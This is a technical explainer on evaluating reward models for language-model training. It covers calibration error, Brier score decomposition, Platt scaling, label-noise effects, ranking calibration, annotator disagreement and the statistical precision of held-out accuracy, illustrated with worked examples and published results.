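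In the worked example, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.018, so most of the 0.058 reflects real miscalibration. Almost all the evidence for this comes from the third bin, where the gap is nine standard errors. The gap is 1.5 standard errors in the second bin and less than half of one in the first. A developer can estimate the chance level for any dataset by simulating an outcome for each pair from the model's own probability, calculating the ECE, and repeating this a few hundred times.

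Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of pairs. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, the predictions of smaller models clustered around 0.5. When this happens, equal-width bins leave few pairs at the edges, which makes the estimates there noisy. Bins with equal numbers of pairs give more evenly precise estimates, but the last bin might stretch from 0.75 to 1 and average over very different predictions.

Comparing published ECE figures takes care. Shen and colleagues report an ECE of 0.183 for a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons for testing reward models. The reward models in *RewardUQ*, some of them trained on the same dataset, typically stayed below 0.10 on RewardBench. But they used different base models, and *RewardUQ* considered only training settings that kept the ECE within 0.05 on validation data. *RewardUQ* also calculates calibration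 separately for each of RewardBench's four categories, then averages the results, so overconfidence on safety questions can't cancel out under-confidence on chat.

### Measures without bins

The Brier score and the log loss can be computed without bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.92 adds (1 − 0.92)² = 0.006 if it is right and 0.92² = 0.85 if it is wrong. The log loss is the training loss computed on held-out pairs, and the same prediction adds 0.08 if right and 2.53 if wrong. As confidence approaches 1, the Brier penalty for a mistake approaches 1, while the log loss grows without limit. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the log loss, even if they are counted as mistakes only because the labels are wrong.

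The labelling trap doesn't affect either measure. Swapping the two answers turns a prediction of 0.92 into 0.08 and an outcome of 1 into 0, so the prediction and outcome still differ by 0.08.

Predicting 0.5 for every pair gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. In the worked example, the reward model gets 0.225 and 0.656. Only 0.006 of its Brier score comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Another 0.218 comes from the variation in outcomes within each bin, and would remain even if confidence matched accuracy in every bin.

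Since the Brier score also depends on how well a model tells answers apart, it can rank models differently from the ECE. Zhou and Biyik found this on a simulated walking task. Their own method had the lowest ECE, but a version of a rival method, which trains five separate reward models, had a lower Brier score. Most of their labels were simulated. When they used crowdworkers' choices instead, none of the five methods they compared did well on their main measure, the held-out log-likelihood, which is the log loss with its sign reversed. They attribute this to differences in what the crowdworkers preferred.

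### Correcting the scale afterwards

A developer can correct an overconfident reward model without retraining it. The simplest way is to multiply every score difference by a constant, chosen to give the lowest log loss on labelled pairs. If all pairs in a bin of the worked example have the same score difference, the best constant is about 0.56. The three confidences become 0.53, 0.62 and 0.80, and the ECE falls from 0.058 to 0.023. Some error remains because the best constant differs between bins, at about 0.8 for the first two and about 0.5 for the third. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the answers doesn't change.

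Choosing a and measuring the ECE on the same pairs makes the calibration look better than it is. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used separate pairs for the two steps. Its reward model learned from the follow-up messages of chatbot users instead of from preference pairs. A language model sorted this feedback into levels, and the reward model learned from four of them, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). For each answer, the reward model predicts the probabilities that the feedback level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus these three probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give a score of 2.7.

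Such scores lie between 1 and 4, and training does not ensure that their differences equal log-odds. Peng and colleagues therefore used Platt scaling, which computes the confidence as σ(a × score difference + b). They fitted a and b on half of the pairs from one part of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, and tested calibration on the other half. Confidence and accuracy were strongly correlated.

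An ECE measured after Platt scaling applies to the reward model combined with the two fitted numbers, a and b, on pairs like those used for fitting. Other prompts or annotators may need different values. This ECE also isn't comparable with one for uncorrected scores, such as the 0.183 that Shen and colleagues report.

The constant b should be 0 if the order of the two answers is arbitrary, since otherwise the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A don't add up to 1. If every pair used for fitting lists the chosen answer first, fitting b leads back to the labelling trap, because the higher b is, the more probable every recorded outcome looks.

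Peng and colleagues also plotted accuracy on only the pairs whose score difference exceeds a threshold, along with the share of pairs that remain. In the worked example, accuracy is 65 per cent on all pairs, 72 per cent on the 600 pairs with a confidence of at least 0.70, and 78 per cent on the 300 most confident. A developer could use the plot to decide which pairs to send to people or to a stronger model. But tripling the scores would change the probabilities without changing the order of the pairs, so the plot can't show whether the probabilities are correct.

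### Checking a range of probabilities

Some reward models give a range for each score. In one design covered by *RewardUQ*, 20 small networks score every answer. The model's score is the average of theirs, and the range extends two standard deviations either side. The training loss includes a term that can keep each network's scores centred near zero. Without it, one network's scores could all be much higher than another's, because adding a constant to all of a network's scores doesn't change its predictions. The ranges would then be wide even if every network gave the same score differences between answers.

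Suppose one answer scores 2 ± 0.3 and another scores 1 ± 0.3. The score difference is between 0.4 and 1.6, so the probability that the first answer wins is between 0.60 and 0.83. *RewardUQ* groups pairs into bins by their lower bound on this probability and counts an error only if the first answer wins less often than the bound. If it wins 57 per cent of the pairs with a lower bound of 0.60, the error is 0.03, whereas if it wins 65 per cent, there is no error. The average error, weighted by bin size, is the expected bound calibration error. Upper bounds give the same figure if the dataset is doubled to include each pair in both orders, because the upper bound for A over B is one minus the lower bound for B over A.

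A model can get a perfect bound calibration error by always giving a range from 0 to 1. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often the score ranges of the two answers don't overlap, and how many of these confident rankings are correct. With two small open Qwen3 base models, the bound calibration error stayed below 0.01. Across a wider set of models, it typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the 20-network design on a base model with 32 billion parameters.

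### From pairs to four answers

Best-of-n selects one answer from several, so a developer may want to know how likely that answer is to be the best. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to this case. An answer's probability of being best is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the answers. If A, B, C and D score 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities of being best are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The probability of a full ranking is the product of each answer's probability of being the best of those not yet ranked, so the order A, B, C, D has a probability of 0.64 × 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.31.

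These predictions allow for three kinds of calibration:

- Pairwise calibration: when the model gives one answer a probability of 0.73 of beating another, it does so 73 per cent of the time.
- Top-1 calibration: when the model gives an answer a probability of 0.64 of being the best in its group, it is the best 64 per cent of the time.
- Full-ranking calibration: when the model predicts a particular set of probabilities for all 24 possible orders, each order occurs as often as predicted.

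*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model calibrated on full rankings is also calibrated on partial rankings, including pairs, and on the top places, though the reverse doesn't hold.

For example, suppose a language model responds to a request for advice with three similar answers in prose and one in verse. Three-quarters of annotators rank the verse first, and the rest rank it last. They all order the prose answers at random. The reward model gives the three prose answers equal scores and scores the verse 1.1 points higher, which gives it a probability of 0.75 of beating each prose answer. Every pairwise probability is correct, but the Plackett–Luce model gives the verse a probability of only 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.5 of being best, when the true figure is 0.75. It also predicts that the verse will come second 30 per cent of the time, although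 no annotator ranks it second.

Averaging over different prompts can hide errors in a ranking's probability too. Suppose the model gives the order A, B, C, D a probability of 0.3 for both coding questions and requests for poems, but the order occurs 20 per cent of the time for coding questions and 40 per cent for poems. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the average is 30 per cent and the prediction looks correct. Full-ranking calibration exposes the error if the model's probabilities for the other orders differ between the two kinds of prompt, because it then evaluates the two kinds separately.

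Full-ranking calibration is hard to measure. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, of which any test set contains only a tiny fraction. Many datasets also don't record full rankings. If a benchmark records only which of four answers is correct, a developer can measure top-1 calibration but has no labels for the order of the other three. The choice of which calibration to measure matters in practice, because Thies and colleagues found substantial differences between calibration for partial rankings and for the top places when they tested common ranking models.

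### Other uses of the word "calibration"

Some papers on reward models use "calibration" in a different sense. *InfAlign* (2024), a method for training language models whose answers will go through a procedure such as best-of-n, replaces each answer's score with its rank among the starting model's answers to the same prompt. An answer that outscores 90 of 100 such answers gets a calibrated score of 0.9. This puts all prompts on a common scale, but it involves no human choices. Tripling every score would not change the result, so this kind of calibration can't detect overconfidence.

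Some reward models overrate the answers of particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the answers of anonymous language models, to correct this. It aims for one language model's answers to outscore another's about as often as the website's users would prefer them. A reward model could achieve this on average and still misjudge many individual pairs of answers.

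Thies and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues that is closer to the usual meaning of calibration. It trains a group of reward models to reflect disagreement among people. If 30 per cent of annotators prefer one answer to another, about 30 per cent of the reward models should give it the higher score.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length by estimating how scores rise with the length of an answer and subtracting the part that length predicts. This may also remove some real quality if longer answers tend to be better. The correction can change the ranking, unlike multiplying every score difference by a positive constant. Suppose a 400-word answer scores 2.0 and a 100-word answer scores 1.5, and the estimate attributes 0.8 points to the extra 300 words. The longer answer drops to 1.2, so the shorter one now scores 0.3 higher. The Bradley–Terry formula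 then predicts that 57 people in 100 would prefer the shorter answer, a prediction that can only be checked against people's actual choices.

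## What a low calibration error does and does not show

A low ECE means that a reward model's confidence is close to its accuracy, which can be as true of a useless model as of a good one. For example, a developer might test three reward models on pairs of answers listed in random order, so that the first answer wins half the time. Model A gives every answer the same score. Model B always has a confidence of 0.70 and is right in 70 per cent of pairs. Model C always has a confidence of 0.95 and is right in 80 per cent.

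| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 (guessing) | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| C, rescaled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |

Reward model A has a perfect ECE but does no better than chance at picking the preferred answer. C picks the preferred answer most often, despite having the worst ECE. Its overconfidence is also easy to correct, because multiplying all its score differences by 0.47 lowers its confidence to 0.80 without changing the order of any answers. Rescaling has no effect on A because its score differences are all zero.

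### How the Brier score splits

The Brier score puts C ahead of B and B ahead of A because it rewards a model for telling answers apart as well as for honest confidence. A little algebra separates the two. Group the pairs by the predicted probability p that the first-listed answer wins, and let f be the share of pairs in the group in which it does win. The mean squared error within the group is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

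The second term equals 0.25 − (f − 0.5)², so the average over all pairs is

Brier score = 0.25 + average of (p − f)² − average of (f − 0.5)².

The 0.25 is the base uncertainty, the score for predicting 0.5 every time. The average of (p − f)² is the calibration error, which uses the same gaps as the ECE but squares each one. The average of (f − 0.5)² is the resolution, which grows as the observed frequencies move away from 50 per cent. Higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it.

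For model C, f is 0.8 when the model prefers the first-listed answer and 0.2 when it prefers the other. Its resolution is therefore 0.3² = 0.09, its calibration error is 0.15² = 0.0225, and its Brier score is 0.25 + 0.0225 − 0.09 = 0.1825. Model B has no calibration error but a resolution of only 0.04.

Resolution also differs from accuracy. Suppose model D has a confidence of 0.9 on half the pairs and is right on 90 per cent of them, and scores both responses equally in each of the remaining pairs. If those ties are broken at random, D's accuracy is 70 per cent, the same as B's, and both models have an ECE of zero. But D's resolution is 0.08, twice B's, because D's scores separate the pairs it usually gets right from the ties. A developer could send the tied pairs to people to judge.

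In the previous section's worked example of 1,000 pairs, the reward model has a resolution of only 0.032. Perfect calibration would improve its Brier score by 0.006, and any further improvement would have to come from telling answers apart better.

Disagreement between annotators limits how low a model's Brier score can go. If annotators split 73 to 27 on every pair, a model that predicted every split exactly would have a resolution of 0.23² = 0.053 and a Brier score of 0.197. The same score would be poor on a dataset where annotators nearly always agree, so Brier scores are only comparable between models tested on the same pairs.

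### The case for the ECE

Zeng, Dai and colleagues argue in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) that developers should report a reward model's ECE alongside its accuracy, because the ECE predicts how good the language model trained with it will be. They used five sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, conversations with an assistant, answers researched on the web, and summaries. A reward model trained on one set often did poorly on the others.

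The team trained reward models on all five datasets in two ways. The first was ordinary training on the mixed data. The second was their own method, MORE, which weights the datasets at each training step so that the combined adjustment to the model's last layer is as small as possible. The aim is to learn what the datasets have in common and to keep any one of them from skewing the scores.

With Llama 2 7B as the base model, the two reward models were almost equally accurate on the helpfulness and harmlessness test pairs. Ordinary training reached 72.40 per cent and MORE 72.32 per cent, a difference of about four pairs. But the ECE was 0.0284 for ordinary training and 0.0143 for MORE.

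Zeng and colleagues then used both reward models to train Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca wrote four answers to each prompt, and for each reward model the team trained a version of Alpaca further on the highest-scoring answers. GPT-4 compared the two versions. The one trained with MORE won 45 per cent of the comparisons, tied 23 per cent and lost 32 per cent. The results were nearly the same with two smaller base models.

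Better calibration as such can't be what improved the answers, even though the ECE seems to have reflected something that accuracy missed. Choosing the best of four answers depends only on their order. The team could have lowered the ordinary model's ECE by multiplying its score differences by a constant, and the model would still have chosen the same answers and produced the same version of Alpaca.

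The two reward models most likely ranked Alpaca's answers differently. This is possible even with equal accuracy, since two models can make the same number of mistakes on different pairs, and Alpaca's answers may differ from those in the test sets. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, supports this explanation. It was lower after MORE than after ordinary training on the helpfulness data (11.97 against 16.93), but higher on the harmlessness data (9.96 against 8.69). The smaller base models showed the same pattern. MORE seems to have selected answers that leaned further towards helpfulness.

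The judge, GPT-4, may also have contributed to the result. Its criteria for helpfulness included "abundant" as well as accurate information, which could have given MORE an advantage if it happened to select longer answers. Chance is a weaker explanation, because the result held for three base models.

Calibration and ranking could also have improved for a shared reason. If ordinary training overweights some feature of an answer, it may spread the scores too widely and put some answers in the wrong order. A high ECE would then be a useful warning, but correcting the ECE alone would not improve the order. In a further experiment, Zeng and colleagues used reward models trained on two to five datasets, and those with a lower ECE produced better versions of Alpaca. But the reward models also differed in their training data, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations either.

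With about 2,300 pairs in each test set, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically get an ECE of 0.010 to 0.015 by chance. MORE's average of 0.0143 is within that range, so it is about as low as could be measured on these test sets. Most of MORE's advantage came from the harmlessness pairs, where the ECE fell from 0.0386 to 0.0206.

The size of the scores is also odd. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence. On the helpfulness pairs, ordinary training gave an accuracy of 72.1 per cent and an ECE of 0.018, so average confidence must have been at least 0.70. That corresponds to a typical score difference of about 0.86, yet the differences that Zeng and colleagues counted as positive outliers averaged only 1.05. Perhaps the outlier figures are on another scale. If not, the team must have calculated the ECE in an unusual way.

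The same paper contains a real counterpart to model A. The team averaged the scores of five reward models, each trained on one dataset. With a 13-billion-parameter base model, this combination had an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.056 for the model trained on the mixed data, so a developer choosing by ECE would have picked the combination. But it was right on only 53.4 per cent of test pairs, averaged over the five test sets, which is barely better than guessing. The model trained on the mixed data was right on 70.9 per cent.

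### How bad labels can improve the ECE

Shen and colleagues damaged a reward model's training data by flipping 30 per cent of the labels in UltraFeedback. This lowered the model's ECE on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086.

The Bradley–Terry loss explains why. Suppose annotators prefer one answer with probability p, and somebody then flips each label with probability 0.3. The share of labels in favour of that answer becomes

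0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

Training pushes the predicted probability towards this share. A preference of 0.95 becomes 0.68, one of 0.80 becomes 0.62, and even a unanimous preference becomes 0.70. A preference of 0.50 stays the same, and all others move towards it. A stronger preference still gives a higher probability, so with enough data the model can learn the same order.

Real datasets are finite, and smaller differences are harder to learn, so reward models lose some accuracy. Across four datasets and four base models, the reward models of Shen and colleagues kept between 79 and 95 per cent of their best accuracy when 30 per cent of labels were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data lost the most accuracy.

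If Model C's training labels had been flipped in the same way, its confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.68. If its accuracy also fell from 80 to 76 per cent, its ECE would fall from 0.15 to 0.08, and it would be under-confident instead of overconfident. But the model would be slightly worse, with its resolution down from 0.09 to 0.068 and its Brier score up from 0.183 to 0.189.

The flipped labels lowered the ECE only because the original model was overconfident on RewardBench. Multiplying its score differences by a constant between 0 and 1 would also have made it less confident, without changing its accuracy. Label noise would not lower the ECE of a model already well calibrated on clean labels, because it would make that model underconfident.

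Calibration error also depends on which labels the developer tests against. If Shen and colleagues had also flipped 30 per cent of the test labels, 0.68 would have been the correct prediction for a preference of 0.95. Real preference data already contains an unknown amount of noise. As the team flipped more labels, predictions moved to 0.5 fastest for models trained on Anthropic's data and on votes from a public chatbot site. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's labels were noisier to begin with. When a reward model has modest confidence and a low ECE, that confidence may therefore reflect a hard question or only careless annotators.

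### Ranking and calibration in recent reward models

Better reward models tend to be better calibrated. Thies and colleagues calculated the top-1 ECE of models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the reward model picks the best of four answers. Their rankings of the models by ECE and by benchmark score agreed strongly but not perfectly.

Some correlation between low ECE and high accuracy is expected, because if two overconfident models have the same average confidence, the more accurate one has the smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that calibration measures something separate from accuracy. Models that break the pattern are more informative, because an accurate model with a high ECE may just need its scores rescaled.

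Across categories, the agreement was strongest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality changes gradually in the first two categories and abruptly in the others. A refusal can be more or less tactful, but a calculation with one wrong sign is wrong even if it looks almost identical to the correct one. A reward model may give the two calculations nearly the same score, implying uncertainty about a question that has a definite answer. This explanation is plausible, but the correlations alone don't test it.

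*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a case in which calibration improved but pairwise accuracy got worse. Its reward model predicts a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. An additional training step uses answers labelled bad, normal or good, and trains the model to put bad answers in grades 1 to 3, normal ones in 4 to 6 and good ones in 7 to 9. On RewardBench, this step cut the ECE of a model with 32 billion parameters from 10.62 to 5.18 per cent, but its accuracy at choosing the better answer fell from 91.3 to 88.9 per cent.

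These ECE figures describe the three quality levels, not preferences between answers. When ECE is low, about 80 per cent of the answers given an 80 per cent chance of being good should be labelled "good". A model can achieve this and still be unable to choose between two good answers, since both belong to the same level. The additional step also trained the model on the kind of label used to measure ECE, so an improvement in ECE is unsurprising. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Accuracy rose from 66.1 to 67.3 per cent on a test of verifiable correctness and fell from 75.6 to 74.8 per cent on another general benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attributes the mixed results to coarse labels, which came from an AI system with some manual correction.

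The same tension appears when a language model with no preference training judges other AI systems. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a 7-billion-parameter model score 56 attempts at a simulated shopping task. Each attempt had a true reward between 0 and 1 that measured how well the purchase matched the request. The model used either generic criteria or criteria that the team had refined on attempts with known outcomes.

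| Criteria | Rank correlation with true reward | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.370 | 0.288 |
| Refined | 0.410 | 0.336 |

The refined criteria gave a slightly better ranking but less accurate scores. Quinn and colleagues explain that the criteria led the judge to give more decisive scores, such as 0.2 and 1.0. If two attempts deserve 0.4 and 0.7, scoring them 0.2 and 1.0 puts them in the right order with an average error of 0.25. Scoring both 0.55 gives an average error of only 0.15 but doesn't show which attempt was better.

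Only the loss of accuracy is well established. The difference in average error was 0.048, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.083. With 56 attempts, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.13. Scoring the same attempts with both sets of criteria makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a difference of 0.04 in rank correlation could still easily be due to chance.

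Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a different kind of rescaling can damage a ranking. They studied rewards that average a judge's scores on several criteria. Meeting one criterion may raise the judge's score far more than meeting another, even when both are supposed to count equally. They used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores separately, so that answers meeting the criterion averaged 1 and the rest averaged 0.

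Rescaling lowered the share of answer groups in a completely correct order from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent on one dataset and from 14.87 to 12.39 per cent on another. When the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, rescaling raised the share slightly on the second dataset, from 2.30 to 3.01 per cent.

This is partly because rescaling magnifies errors on criteria that the judge can barely assess. Suppose that answering in French raises the judge's score by 20 points and a warm tone raises it by 2, with a random error of 5 points on each. The prompt asks for French, and a warm answer in French is compared with a warm answer in English. On the raw scores, the French answer leads by 20 points on average, and the combined random error has a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are normally distributed, the French answer ranks first 98 per cent of the time.

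Rescaling divides the French scores by 20 and the warmth scores by 2. The average lead is now 1, but the combined error is about 3.5, nearly all of it from the warmth scores, so the French answer ranks first only 61 per cent of the time. If the answers differed in warmth alone, rescaling would improve ranking accuracy, but only from 58 to 61 per cent.

Fan and colleagues call the rescaled scores "calibrated" in the sense that each criterion contributes the same average gain. They did not adjust probabilities to match observed frequencies, so their result doesn't imply that correcting a reward model's confidence harms its ranking.

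### Whose preferences the probability should match

When people disagree, a calibrated probability depends on which people the developer asked. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators like short answers, the rest like detailed ones, and each annotator picks the kind they like 95 per cent of the time. The short answer then wins with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. A reward model that predicts 0.59 is perfectly calibrated for the annotators as a whole, even though each annotator picks the short answer either 95 or 5 per cent of the time.

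A predicted probability of 0.59 that an annotator will choose the short answer would be correct if 59 per cent of annotators firmly preferred it, or if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose it 59 per cent of the time. Indifferent users will accept either answer, but divided users would be better served by a language model that asks how much detail they want. A developer can't tell these cases apart with only one label per pair. They would need to know which annotator made each choice, and have the same people judge several similar pairs.

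Conflicting preferences can affect calibration without lowering accuracy. Zeng and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on single datasets with one trained on all five. The combined model had slightly higher average accuracy (70.1 per cent, up from 69.3), but its average ECE was also higher (0.057, up from 0.033). Each single-dataset model had to match only one group of annotators. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so disagreement between annotators may not be the only cause.

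In the group of reward models that Halpern and colleagues proposed in 2025, about 59 per cent should score the short answer higher. A developer can then see that people disagree about which answer is better, and could use different reward models for different users.

A group of reward models could match the split in people's choices on every pair and still combine preferences in ways that few real people do. If 60 per cent of people prefer short answers and 60 per cent prefer a formal tone, the share who want both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Ruling out a mismatch in these combinations requires data on the same person's choices across many pairs.

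A model that predicts grades can also represent disagreement about a single answer. It might give a blunt reply a high chance of grade 2 and a high chance of grade 8, rather than predicting a 5. But *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* treats the grades of two answers as independent, which can make the predicted win rate wrong when the people who like one answer dislike the other. Suppose 60 per cent of people would give answer A an 8 and answer B a 2, and the rest would do the reverse. Then 60 per cent of people prefer A, and nobody considers the answers equal. Even if the model predicts the distribution of grades for each answer perfectly, its formula gives A a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 probability of winning, B a probability of 0.16, and a tie a probability of 0.48.

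Annotators may also differ from the people who will use the language model, just as Anthropic's crowdworkers often disagreed with its researchers. If 30 per cent of users like short answers, compared with 60 per cent of annotators, a user should choose the short answer with probability 0.32. The reward model would predict 0.59 and score the short answer higher, although most users like it less. Its ECE would still be zero on a held-out set labelled by the original annotators.

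## Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Pairwise accuracy on a held-out set is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. It also estimates, within a margin of error, the model's accuracy on a wider set of comparisons, which a percentage from hand-built pairs does not.

A random sample of a project's comparisons reflects the mix of prompts, language models and annotators in everything the project collects. Accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on further comparisons of the same kind, and the developer can calculate the estimate's likely error. The developer can also test every candidate reward model on the same sample.

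A reward model's accuracy can vary widely between test sets, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which test set was used. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports that one reward model for helpfulness had an accuracy of 63.2 per cent on Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, 72.0 per cent on Anthropic's, 75.5 per cent on OpenAI's summaries and 80.0 per cent on a dataset from Stanford.

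Accuracy can even fall well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. SteamSHP-XL, a reward model from the team behind the Stanford dataset, got 75.7 per cent on that dataset but only 34.2 per cent on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so it must have consistently favoured some quality that the labellers marked down. Bai and colleagues found that their own models trained mainly on helpfulness also did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. If a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, for example, a model that has learned to reward thorough, willing answers will pick the more harmful one.

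### How precise a percentage is

If a reward model is right on a share p of n independent pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At an accuracy of 65 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is ±5.2 percentage points for 320 pairs, ±3.0 for 1,000 and ±1.7 for 3,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

The formula understates the margin of error when the pairs aren't independent. A conversation in Anthropic's data typically contains about four comparisons. They share a topic, a crowdworker and much of their text, so a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The 3,000 comparisons then give only as much precision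 as 1,875 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.7 to 2.2 points.

A developer who doesn't know ρ can resample the test set a few hundred times, drawing whole conversations at random with replacement, and see how much the accuracy varies. Each conversation should also go entirely into either the training data or the test set. Otherwise the reward model may train on the first half of a conversation and be tested on the second half.

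Having few annotators also limits what held-out accuracy can show. When Anthropic reviewed its crowdworkers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. Adding more comparisons from the same 20 people gives a more precise estimate of how often the model agrees with them, but does little to show how well it would match anybody else.

Choosing the best of many test scores also overstates accuracy. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a reward model, each with a true accuracy of 65 per cent, and tests each on a different sample of 1,000 pairs. The best will probably score about 68 per cent by luck. Using the same pairs for all 20 reduces the effect, because similar models make many of the same mistakes, but the best-scoring version still needs a final test on pairs that were not used to choose it.

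### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose reward model A is right on 65 per cent of 3,000 pairs and model B on 67 per cent of a different 3,000. The margin of error for the difference is ±2.4 points, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. B's pairs might also have been easier.

Now suppose both models score the same 3,000 pairs.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,830 | 120 |
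| A wrong | 180 | 870 |

The accuracies are again 65 and 67 per cent, but the models were both right or both wrong on 2,700 of the pairs, so only the other 300 help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about 150 of these, with a standard deviation of 8.7. B was right on 180, almost 3.5 standard deviations above 150, which would rarely happen by chance. The margin of error for the difference is now ±1.1 points instead of ±2.4.

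Readers can't do this calculation from a published table of accuracies, which shows only totals. A developer who keeps the result for every pair can do it, and can also read the 300 disagreements to find out what kind of pair B handles better.

### When a quarter of the labels are wrong

Suppose a reward model picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time, and somebody flips a quarter of the test labels at random. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is intact, and also when it is wrong and the label is flipped:

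0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

A perfect model would score 75 per cent on this test, and a model that guesses would still score 50. This halves the differences between models' scores, so two models that are really four points apart appear to be two points apart. Detecting the smaller gap takes about four times as many pairs.

If the developer knew the share of flipped labels, e, they could recover the true accuracy by subtracting e from the measured accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − 2e. In the example, this gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.90. In practice nobody knows e, and agreement between people gives only a rough idea of it.

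The agreement of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers is a case in point. Suppose every pair has one better answer, and both groups independently miss it at the same rate, e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.63,

which gives an e of about 0.25. On these assumptions, the crowdworkers' labels would be as noisy as those in the example, and a model that was right 90 per cent of the time would score about 70 on them.

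Bai and colleagues call their agreement poor compared with two OpenAI projects. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, annotators agreed with researchers about 77 per cent of the time, and the InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Agreement of 77 per cent implies an error rate of about 13 per cent, so the same reward model would score 79 per cent. Two projects could therefore report accuracies nine points apart for equally good models.

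A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not an upper limit on its accuracy. Two people who each choose the worse answer 25 per cent of the time agree on only 63 per cent of pairs, while a model that always picked the better answer would agree with either of them on 75 per cent. A reward model trained on many people's choices can average out some of their mistakes. Anthropic's largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, though with about 320 pairs the difference could be chance. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

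In Meta's *Llama 2*, three annotators rated each comparison between two language models on a seven-point scale. The paper measures their agreement with Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the language models were about equally good. It allows for chance and gives credit for near misses, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 63 per cent. The lower agreement between evenly matched models does suggest that mistakes and disagreements are concentrated in close pairs rather than scattered at random.

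Annotators also make some mistakes consistently. Random errors make a good reward model look worse than it is, but consistent ones can make a bad model look better if it has learned them. For example, a model that learned the Anthropic crowdworkers' preference for answers with broken web links would match more of their labels.

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried to clean Anthropic's data, including its test sets. They had GPT-4 choose between the two answers in each pair four times. If it picked the same answer at least three times, they labelled that answer as the better one, whatever the original label. They discarded pairs with a two-to-two split, identical or empty answers, or a toxic chosen answer.

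On the cleaned version of the mixed test set, ten reward models from earlier research scored between 46.3 and 80.2 per cent. One of them, Beaver-7B, scored 61.8 per cent on harmlessness but only 25.4 per cent on one of the helpfulness sets. The paper's main criticism is that many alignment papers had used such models without reporting their accuracy.

The cleaned labels also have weaknesses. Asking GPT-4 four times reveals when it is unsure, but a bias, such as one towards longer answers, would affect all four choices. A reward model trained on GPT-4's judgements would also have an advantage on the cleaned set. Discarding the pairs on which GPT-4's choices were split removes many of the hardest pairs, so accuracy should be higher on the cleaned set than on the original even if every original label was correct.

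### Clear preferences and close calls

Meta's annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was on a four-point scale. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of new data for testing, and *Llama 2* reports the accuracy of its two reward models at each point on the scale. The table below shows the helpfulness model's accuracy on the helpfulness test set and the safety model's accuracy on the safety test set.

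| Chosen answer was | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

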